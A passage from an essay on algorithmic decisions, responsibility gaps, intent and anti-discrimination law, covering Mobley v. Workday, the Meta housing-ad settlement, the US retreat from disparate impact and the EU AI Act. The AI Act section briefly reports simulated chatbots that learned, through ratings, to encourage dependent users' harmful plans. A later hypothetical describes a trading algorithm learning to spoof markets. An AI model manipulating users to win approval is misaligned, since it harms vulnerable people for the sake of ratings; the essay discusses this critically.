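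It is harder to say how much of this the algorithm causes. The drivers are independent contractors whom the companies can drop at short notice, and a human manager with the same power might also use it without warning. Donoghue answers that people can learn to predict what a manager will do by talking to him, noticing his moods and hearing from colleagues what annoys him, but they cannot do this with an app. He doubts that better explanations would make up for this. A driver might learn from a message that three more trips on Friday would have earned her a £75 bonus, but that helps her next week only if the rule is still the same.

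### Relying on what nobody understands

Ferreira's *Inscrutable processes* addresses the wider worry that decisions nobody can explain threaten people's agency. If I can't see why a system recommends one thing over another, I can't tell when it is misleading me, how to repair it or whom to hold accountable. Ferreira distinguishes systems that are obscure because their owners hide them from systems that are obscure because no human could follow thousands of factors at once. He sets aside the first problem, which is political, to concentrate on the second.

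Ferreira replies that people have always relied on reasoning they couldn't follow. A small child who stays away from a hot stove because her parents told her to is as safe from burns as one who understands heat. Patients follow doctors in the same way, and one court may accept another's ruling without reviewing the arguments again. Ferreira calls this a division of deliberative labour. It lets people reach ends they couldn't reach by their own understanding, so a rule against relying on anything we don't understand would reduce what we can do.

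One of his examples is a bank manager who uses an algorithm to sort applications for business loans. Customers' reviews may help the algorithm predict whether a small firm will repay. The manager can't explain how much weight the reviews carry, but if the sorting is right often enough, good businesses get loans and the bank earns money.

Ferreira assumes for the sake of argument that the process works and serves a worthwhile end. He also admits that people who don't understand a process can't extend its lessons to new cases. A manager who notices that reviews matter will easily give them too much importance. Not understanding the process is a much bigger problem for an applicant like Marta, who has to plan around the recommendation, than for the manager, who only has to follow it. She can't tell from "good reviews help" or "a steady job helps" whether another year of effort will be enough.

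The manager in the example chose to rely on the algorithm and it helps him do his job, whereas applicants didn't choose it and those it wrongly rejects don't share in the benefit. Ferreira is right that an inscrutable process can extend the agency of people who take part in it. But whether it extends Marta's agency depends on whether it gets her case right, and on whether she can go elsewhere when it doesn't.

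### The case for an impersonal rule

Being refused by a formula still has significant advantages over being refused by a hostile official. The official can change his reasons each time an applicant answers them, demand favours, punish her for complaining, and treat her neighbour differently for no reason. A formula has no feelings toward the applicant and, as Wang and colleagues grant, can be more consistent than human judgment. Its owner can also find an error by testing thousands of cases and correct it for everyone at once, which nobody can do with the prejudices of a thousand landlords.

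In Hayek's version of this argument, general rules, even when the state enforces them, leave people free in a way that commands do not. He thinks a rule that applies to everyone in the same circumstances resembles a law of nature, because people can find out what will follow from their actions and plan accordingly. Where the state must impose an unforeseeable burden, such as jury service, he prefers drawing lots to letting an official choose who bears it, because a lottery doesn't subject anyone to another person's will.

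He even sees indifference as a kind of protection. A baker who sells bread to strangers for profit doesn't care what they do with the strength it gives them. If he served only those whose purposes he approved of, his customers would have to please him. Similarly, a lender who looks only at the chance of repayment doesn't ask whether Marta goes to church or how she votes. An applicant can therefore have good reason to prefer a system that takes no personal interest in her. This doesn't refute Hindriks, since a lender can be indifferent to her private life and still care whether it has treated her correctly.

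But Hayek's comparison with natural laws holds only if people know the rule beforehand and can avoid what triggers it. Natural laws stay fixed, but people can't learn a secret formula beforehand if its owner refits it every year. And if the formula counts things Marta can't alter, such as an old default, she can't avoid triggering it. If the landlord in the first version of her story had posted an honest, fixed list of requirements, she might have been better able to plan than she was with the score.

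A lottery could also help when many landlords use the same score. Suppose ten landlords do, and each gives applicants just below the cut-off a 30% chance of acceptance, drawing separately. Such an applicant would have about a 3% chance (0.7^10) of being rejected by all ten, whereas a fixed cut-off would make this certain. The landlords would take on some riskier tenants. The lottery would involve no more interest in Marta than the formula did, but she would probably not be rejected by every landlord.

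## Who answers for effects that nobody intended

Marta may want someone to explain the score that led to her being refused a loan or a flat, correct it, or compensate her for the harm it did. In *The responsibility gap* (2004), Matthias argues that nobody is responsible for the harm some machines cause. Traditionally, a machine's maker or operator answers for what it does. But neither can predict how a machine that learns will behave, so Matthias concludes that it would be wrong to hold them responsible or liable. Society could stop using such machines, which he thinks is unrealistic, or accept the gap.

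The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* presents the argument that the less people can directly control a computer system or intervene in its behaviour, the less reasonable it is to hold them responsible for it.

The lender's yearly loop of scores, rates and retraining fits this description better than its finished model does. Nobody at the lender planned or predicted that the loop would push defaults in Marta's group from 30% to 75%. The finished model doesn't fit well because its formula stays fixed for a year and the staff can calculate any applicant's score.

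### What people can still answer for

People choose what a system forecasts and what happens to those it scores, even if nobody can predict its behaviour. The lender's managers decided to charge more for higher predicted risk. They are answerable for that decision even if some of the scores surprise them, just as the healthcare system was answerable for using costs to decide who needed extra care.

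People can also answer for neglect, even when they couldn't have predicted the particular harm. The owner of a dog that bites doesn't know whom it will bite next, but he knows enough to keep it on a lead. The managers couldn't have known that Marta would default because of her rate, but anyone who sets repayments knows that larger ones are harder to pay, and the managers could have checked how much harder.

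Matthias's argument also weakens once someone has measured an effect. The people running the system can then predict it, and if they carry on, they can no longer say that they did not foresee it.

In the remaining cases, even the kind of harm was unforeseeable and everyone took reasonable care. Nobody deserves blame, but someone may still owe compensation. If a driver's well-maintained brakes suddenly fail and he hits a fence, the law can make him or his insurer pay even if he did nothing wrong. Matthias could reply that people who have suffered harm often want someone to admit to having wronged them, as well as money, and in these cases nobody has wronged them. That is true, but it is also true of ordinary accidents.

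### The lender before and after an audit

How much the lender is to blame depends on what its managers knew and when. Lawyers call someone *negligent* if they fail to notice a risk that a reasonable person would have noticed. Someone is *reckless* if they are aware of a serious and unjustified risk and take it anyway.

At launch, the managers intend to make a profit by charging rates that match the risk. They foresee that some borrowers will default, but it doesn't occur to them that the rates will cause defaults. If other lenders routinely test whether rates cause defaults, the managers are negligent. If one of their own analysts warned them and they launched without looking into it, they are reckless. If nobody in the business had reason to suspect a large effect, they may be neither.

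In the third year, an auditor picks 1,000 high-scoring applicants at random and gives them the ordinary rate, and 300 of them default. In a similar group of 1,000 who pay the high rate, 750 default, so the high rate causes about 450 extra defaults per thousand loans. If the high rate never prevents a default, 450 of those 750 borrowers, or 60%, would have repaid at the ordinary rate. This matters to Marta because a claimant in an ordinary civil case usually has to show only that something more likely than not caused the harm.

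Suppose the managers read the audit and then make 10,000 more loans at the same rates. They expect about 4,500 extra defaults and can be virtually certain of thousands. By Ashton's tests, they obliquely intend some of these defaults, though not any particular borrower's. They are also reckless towards every borrower, because the rate raises each one's risk of default by 45 percentage points.

| Stage | What the managers intend | What they foresee | What they ignore |
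|---|---|---|---|
| Launch | Profit from rates that match risk | Some defaults, but none caused by the rates | Possibly a risk they should have noticed, or a warning |
| Audit | The same | That the high rate causes many defaults | Nothing, if they act on the result |
| New loans at the same rates | The same, unless defaults are now part of the plan | Thousands of extra defaults | The risk to each borrower |

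The managers would have direct intent only if they charged the rates in order to cause defaults, for instance because they had found that late fees made defaulting borrowers profitable. Their internal messages might reveal this, but the default figures would look the same either way.

The managers may need time to respond. A lender that keeps charging the old rates for a month while it tests new ones is in a different position from one that hides the audit. Who has read the report also matters, because if the auditor knows about the effect and the board doesn't, it is unclear whether "the lender" knows.

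If knowledge increases blame, managers have a reason not to commission audits. Courts partly address this through the doctrine of *wilful blindness*, which in some circumstances treats people who deliberately avoid learning a fact as though they knew it. The doctrine doesn't cover managers who never thought to look, so holding them responsible would require a duty to test.

### Discrimination with and without intent

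US discrimination law has two kinds of claim, which treat intention differently. One is *disparate treatment*, which is intentional discrimination. For example, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal employment discrimination law, sued the tutoring company iTutorGroup in 2022, alleging that it had programmed its software to reject female applicants aged 55 or over and male applicants aged 60 or over. The company settled in 2023 for $365,000.

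*Disparate impact* is an unjustified uneven effect on a protected group, whether or not anyone intended it. The idea comes from the Supreme Court's 1971 decision in *Griggs v. Duke Power*. A power company in North Carolina required a high-school diploma for its better jobs, although it hadn't shown that the work needed one. In the 1960 census, 34% of the state's white men had finished high school, compared with 12% of its Black men. The Court ruled that the requirement was unlawful even if the company had meant no harm. Greenberg Traurig's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Regarding Disparate-Impact Liability* recounts that Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII, the main employment discrimination law, in 1991.

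A policy with uneven effects can still be lawful. Potomac Law's *Disparate Impact Under Fire* explains that an employer can defend such a policy by showing that the business needs it. Even then, the claimant can win by showing that the employer refused an alternative that would have met the same need with less harm.

In this area of law, knowing that a policy will have an uneven effect doesn't amount to intending it. In 1979 the Supreme Court considered a Massachusetts rule that favored military veterans for many state jobs. Over 98% of the state's veterans were men, so legislators must have known that the rule would keep women out. The Court upheld it, because intentional discrimination means choosing a policy "because of" its effect on a group, not merely "in spite of" it. This test is closer to Anscombe's notion of intention than to the criminal law's. A jury in England may find that a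 man who bombed an aircraft for the insurance money intended the deaths he foresaw, but someone who merely foresees a policy's uneven effect hasn't discriminated intentionally.

Neither claim covers steering itself. If recent immigrants pay more because the lender uses job tenure, they may have a claim based on national origin. But if the lender's rates pushed borrowers of every background into default equally often, there would be no disparate impact, regardless of how many defaulted.

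### Mobley v. Workday

Derek Mobley's lawsuit against Workday, whose software employers use to screen job applicants, shows how the two kinds of claim can fare against a predictive system. Mobley, who is Black and over 40 and has anxiety and depression, brought both. Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California ruled on them in *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024). At that stage, she had to assume his factual allegations were true.

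The judge in Mobley v. Workday dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination. Mobley had argued that Workday knew its tools had discriminatory effects, but being "merely aware" of an effect isn't enough to show intent. She said he could ask to restore these claims if evidence of intent emerged.

The disparate-impact claims survived. For these, Mobley had to point to a significant disparity, a specific practice and a causal link between them. The practice was the use of Workday's screening tools, which he said had learned from biased data. As evidence of the disparity, Lin accepted Mobley's failure to get any of more than 100 jobs for which he said he was qualified, including one that matched the work he was already doing for the same company as a contractor. The timing of the rejections suggested that software had made them, since one arrived at 1:50 in the morning, 55 minutes after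 he applied.

Workday also argued that it only sold software and employed none of these people. Lin tested this argument by imagining a vendor that sells employers a tool it knows will screen out everyone who attended a historically Black college. The employers don't know this, so they have no discriminatory intent. If the law doesn't cover the vendor either, nobody is liable for the vendor's intentional discrimination. She held that a company can be liable as an employer's "agent" if the employer has handed over to it a traditional function such as rejecting candidates, whether a person or a program carries it out. If an employer uses a spreadsheet to sort applicants by age, the spreadsheet's maker isn't liable, because the spreadsheet plays no part in the decision.

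In May 2025 Lin provisionally allowed applicants over 40 to join a collective age claim. Akin's *District Court Grants Preliminary Certification of Collective Action for Discrimination Claim* explains that she treated the use of Workday's recommendation system as a single policy affecting all of them. In March 2026 she confirmed that job applicants can bring disparate-impact claims under the federal age discrimination law, although two federal appeals courts elsewhere have ruled that they can't (HR Dive, 2026). In June she let most of the California-law claims proceed. According to Black Enterprise's *Workday Loses Bid To Dismiss AI Hiring Bias Lawsuit* (2026), she also kept a disability claim about "proxy indicators" such as gaps in employment, which can reveal that someone has been ill.

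The current dispute is whether the applicants can sue as a group. In September they asked Lin to certify classes based on race, sex, age and disability. They argued that the case is too expensive and complicated for individuals to bring alone, as Hoff (2026) reports in *Workers Look To Lock In Sweeping Workday AI Bias Class*. On November 10 Workday opposed the request and asked her to break up the age group, which more than 15,000 people have joined. If she agrees, its members' claims would end without a ruling on the merits and they could sue individually, according to Infobae's *Demandan a Workday por presunta discriminación de su software de IA* (2026). She will hear both motions on March 9, 2027.

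Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises Workday's arguments. The company says that each customer chooses which features to switch on and how to configure them, and that employers make the decisions. It says there is no evidence that its AI scored most of the people in the age group. It adds that applicants reported the same results, rejection or silence, from the 112 employers that had enabled one of the disputed features as from nearly 500 that hadn't. No court has decided whether the software discriminated against anyone.

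If applicants to employers that hadn't enabled the features fared just as badly, the software may not have caused the rejections. But similar accounts from rejected applicants don't show that rejection rates were the same. A better comparison would include all applicants, with their ages and scores. Workday says the data the plaintiffs obtained don't contain ages, so this evidence may be hard for either side to produce.

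### Housing advertisements on Facebook

The US Department of Justice sued Meta over housing advertisements in June 2022 and announced a settlement the same day, so it never had to prove intent or an unlawful effect. The department alleged that Meta had designed algorithms that relied on protected characteristics (disparate treatment) and that these algorithms affected groups of users differently (disparate impact).

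Meta paid a civil penalty of $115,054, the most the housing law allowed. It also agreed to stop using "Special Ad Audience", a tool that found users similar to those an advertiser had already chosen, and to change how it delivered housing ads. The second commitment led to the Variance Reduction System.

In January 2023 the two sides agreed that, by the end of that year, Meta had to keep the variance at or below 10% for 91.7% of covered housing ads when measured by sex, and for 81.0% when measured by estimated race or ethnicity. An outside reviewer checked the figures, and the court's oversight was due to last until June 27, 2026.

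A target of this kind gives a company a duty it can meet without anyone having to determine what it intended. But the settlement didn't require the same correction for ads about jobs or credit.

### The federal retreat from disparate impact

On April 23, 2025, President Trump signed an executive order aimed at eliminating disparate-impact liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible". According to the White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Signs Landmark Order to Restore Equality of Opportunity* (2025), he told agencies to give such cases low priority and to review pending investigations, lawsuits and consent judgments that relied on the theory.

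The change most relevant to Marta's lender came on April 22, 2026, when the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau issued a rule removing the "effects test" from the regulation on equal access to credit. The rule took effect on July 21 and is based on the view that the underlying statute bans only intentional discrimination. Legal 500's *CFPB Releases Annual Fair Lending Report For 2025* (2026) adds that the Bureau closed every open examination and investigation based on disparate impact.

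Fair-housing and civil-rights groups are challenging the CFPB's revised ECOA rule in court. Mondaq's *Lawsuit Challenging CFPB's Revised ECOA Rule Moves Forward* (2026) notes that the plaintiffs in the first case didn't ask the judge to suspend the rule while the case proceeds, and that both sides will file arguments until January 12, 2027. Even if the plaintiffs win, borrowers may get no compensation for harm that occurred while the rule was in force. National Law Review's *ECOA's Safe Harbor* explains that the statute protects lenders who follow an official rule in good faith, even if a court later strikes it down.

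The Federal Trade Commission has also announced that it will no longer pursue disparate-impact claims "in any context", according to National Law Review's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact and “Unfair Discrimination” Theories*. On September 29, 2026, the Small Business Administration removed disparate impact from its rules under Title VI, which bars racial discrimination by organisations that receive federal money. The departments of Justice, the Interior, Transportation, Agriculture and Labor had already done the same. But National Law Review's *SBA Drops Disparate Impact but Says Workforce Data Can Still Prove Intent* points out that the government and private litigants can still use unequal outcomes as evidence of intentional discrimination.

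KFF's *HHS's Elimination of Disparate Impact to Determine Discrimination* (2026) describes how the health department also dropped disparate impact theory in a final rule that year. Under that approach, an algorithm that understates Black patients' needs because it predicts costs wouldn't violate Title VI through its effect alone.

The EEOC once supported Mobley's case, citing its own guidance on AI in hiring. It later deleted that guidance, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the agency is now close to withdrawing decades-old guidelines that help employers avoid unintended discrimination.

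The administration argues that the threat of liability for unequal outcomes pushes organisations to take race into account to even them out. This tension is real in algorithmic systems, as the state agency that wanted its business advice to reach women as well as men found when it had to start targeting its ads by gender. The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights argues in *Trump's Executive Order* that the order misunderstands the law. Critics can also point out that a trained model can treat groups unequally without any prejudice, so a law limited to intentional discrimination may miss most of the unequal treatment such models produce. Mobley's intent claims failed before he could look for evidence in Workday's records.

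A president can't repeal a statute by executive order, and Title VII still provides for disparate-impact claims. The Supreme Court accepted such claims under the Fair Housing Act in 2015. Private plaintiffs can therefore still sue over employment and housing, and Duane Morris' *The Class Action Weekly Wire* cites Mobley's case as an example. But a rejected applicant can't order an investigation and may not know that software scored her. As of late 2026, employment discrimination law is largely unchanged but there is less federal enforcement, while in lending the Bureau has changed the rule itself.

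### Manipulation by effect in the EU

The EU's AI Act can also cover harmful effects that a company did not intend. Article 5 bans AI systems that use subliminal techniques, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones, with "the objective, or the effect" of materially distorting people's behaviour. The distortion must noticeably impair someone's ability to make an informed decision, lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have taken, and cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to. A related ban covers systems that exploit people's vulnerability due to age, disability or a particular social or economic situation.

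The phrase "or the effect" suggests that the rule covers distortion nobody intended, although the word "purposefully" suggests that some intent is required. Under guidelines the European Commission published in February 2025, a technique is purposefully manipulative if someone designed it to undermine free choice or if it objectively aims to, even if the companies that supply or use the system did not want this. The Commission recognises that a system may learn manipulative techniques from its training data, or because people give higher ratings to answers that use them.

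This matches what happened with the simulated chatbots that learned to encourage dependent users' harmful plans. If a company released such a chatbot and it harmed real users, the company couldn't defend itself just by saying it had only wanted good ratings. However, the Act's preamble protects companies from a presumption of intent when the distortion results from outside factors they could neither reasonably foresee nor control. The guidelines also aren't binding, and the EU's Court of Justice may read the article differently.

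Marta's loan would probably fall outside the ban. The high rate left her with less money, but the model didn't impair her judgment when she agreed to it. The ban covers manipulation, but most of the steering in lending, policing and medicine works by changing people's circumstances.

The bans have applied since February 2025. A company that breaks them can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. There is little public enforcement so far to show how regulators would apply the words "or the effect". A regulator relying on those words would need evidence of what users would have decided without the system, and the company usually holds that data.

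### Explanation, correction and compensation

A person who can't prove discrimination or manipulation may still have a right to know why a decision went against her. US lenders that refuse credit must give the main reasons, or tell the applicant that she can ask for them. If the lender relied on a credit report, she can get a copy and dispute any errors.

EU data protection law gives people a right, with some exceptions, not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects. Where an exception applies because of a contract or the person's consent, the person can still give their own view, contest the decision and ask for a human to intervene. In a 2023 case about SCHUFA, a German credit-scoring company, the Court of Justice ruled that producing a score is itself an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. A company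 that produces such a score therefore can't avoid these duties by saying that someone else decides.

In 2025 the same court ruled on the case of an Austrian woman who had been refused a mobile phone contract costing about €10 a month after an automated credit check. The court held that she was entitled to a clear account of how the system had used her data to reach its result. A copy of the formula wouldn't be enough, but telling her how different data would have changed the outcome might help. If the company claims the details are a trade secret, a court or regulator can examine them and decide what she may see.

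The AI Act gives people another right to an explanation when certain decisions based on high-risk systems significantly affect them. High-risk systems include most of those used to assess individuals' creditworthiness.

For Marta, such an explanation might be that two more years in her job would have earned her the ordinary rate. That would help her find a mistake in her file. But she wouldn't learn from it that the high rate itself made her more likely to default, because the model didn't use that effect to calculate her score. She could learn this only from an audit like the one in the lending example, and a right to an explanation of her score doesn't give her a right to an audit.

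Compensation is harder to get. The EU has revised its product liability rules to cover software, so people can claim for harm from a defective program without proving that its maker was careless. The new rules apply to products sold from December 2026. But they cover only death, injury, damaged property and destroyed data, not a high interest rate or a refused flat. In 2025 the Commission withdrew a separate proposal on AI liability that would have made it easier to prove fault and causation in such cases.

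### Three ways to assign liability

Legal scholars have suggested several ways to deal with systems that cause harm without a human wrongdoer. One is to define intent so that it can apply to an algorithm. Ashton argues that the law needs such a definition because some acts are crimes only when done for a certain purpose. In financial markets, for instance, traders routinely cancel orders, but placing an order they intend to cancel, to mislead other traders about demand, is the crime of "spoofing". Under US guidance, recklessness isn't enough to make an order spoofing.

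Suppose a bank trains an algorithm to make money and it learns to place and cancel orders as a spoofer would. The bank's staff never planned to spoof, and without a definition of intent for algorithms, nobody can say whether the algorithm intended to. A bank might then prefer an algorithm to a human trader because it carries less legal risk. With an agreed definition, the bank could test the algorithm before using it, and a regulator could act if it failed the test. Ashton doesn't propose to punish algorithms, and he accepts that an algorithm's intent wouldn't prove its owner's intent, although it might be evidence of it.

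The best objection to Ashton's proposal is that a precise definition of intent would clear many harmful systems. Neither the lender's model nor its yearly retraining intends anyone to default, so a court that looked for intent would correctly find none, and Marta would be no better off. The proposal suits crimes that depend on purpose, but those are only a small part of the problem.

In *The Law of AI Is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024), Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin argue that because AI programs have no intentions, the law should judge them by objective standards, such as whether they behaved with reasonable care. The people and companies behind the programs should be held responsible. The law could also presume that a program intends the reasonably foreseeable results of what it does. They also argue that a company shouldn't be able to lower its duty of care by replacing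 a human with a program.

A court judging the lender might compare the cost of a precaution with the harm it could be expected to prevent. Suppose an audit would have cost $100,000, and before launch there was a 10% chance that the rates would cause $5 million of harm. The expected harm was $500,000, so a reasonable lender would have paid for the audit. The court can reach this verdict without knowing what the managers intended or whether the model has a goal.

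This approach works least well for the acts that worry Ashton. Two trading programs may cancel the same orders with the same effect on prices, one because new information arrived and the other because it never meant to trade. A law that treats every foreseeable effect as intended may ban honest trading along with spoofing, while one that requires only reasonable care may miss the deception that made spoofing a crime. Courts would also have to decide how much testing is reasonable in industries where few companies do any.

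The remaining proposal is to attribute the system's conduct to the organisation that uses it. Companies already answer for what their employees do at work, and the legal scholar Mihailis Diamantis has argued that a company's algorithms can be part of its "mind" too. US courts have sometimes treated a company as knowing the sum of what its employees know. In 1987 a federal appeals court accepted this reasoning for a bank, which therefore couldn't plead ignorance on the grounds that each employee knew only a part. On that reasoning, the lender knows what its auditor found even if no board member has read the report.

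Attribution prevents a company from blaming its software to avoid responsibility, which was also Lin's concern in Mobley's case. But it can identify who is responsible for an effect without showing that they did anything wrong. If nobody at the lender and nothing in its software intended Marta's default, treating them as one agent doesn't create an intention. The law would still need a standard of care, or a rule that the lender pays regardless of fault.

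It can also be hard to say which organisation the system belongs to. Workday says it made none of the hiring decisions, while an employer may say it only followed the recommendations. When Marta applied for the flat, the landlord relied on a screening company's score, and that company may have bought its records from someone else. Making the landlord pay would encourage him to choose his supplier carefully, but he can't inspect the formula. If the screening company had to pay instead, the people who can change the formula would have an incentive to do so, though they may never learn what the landlord did with the score.
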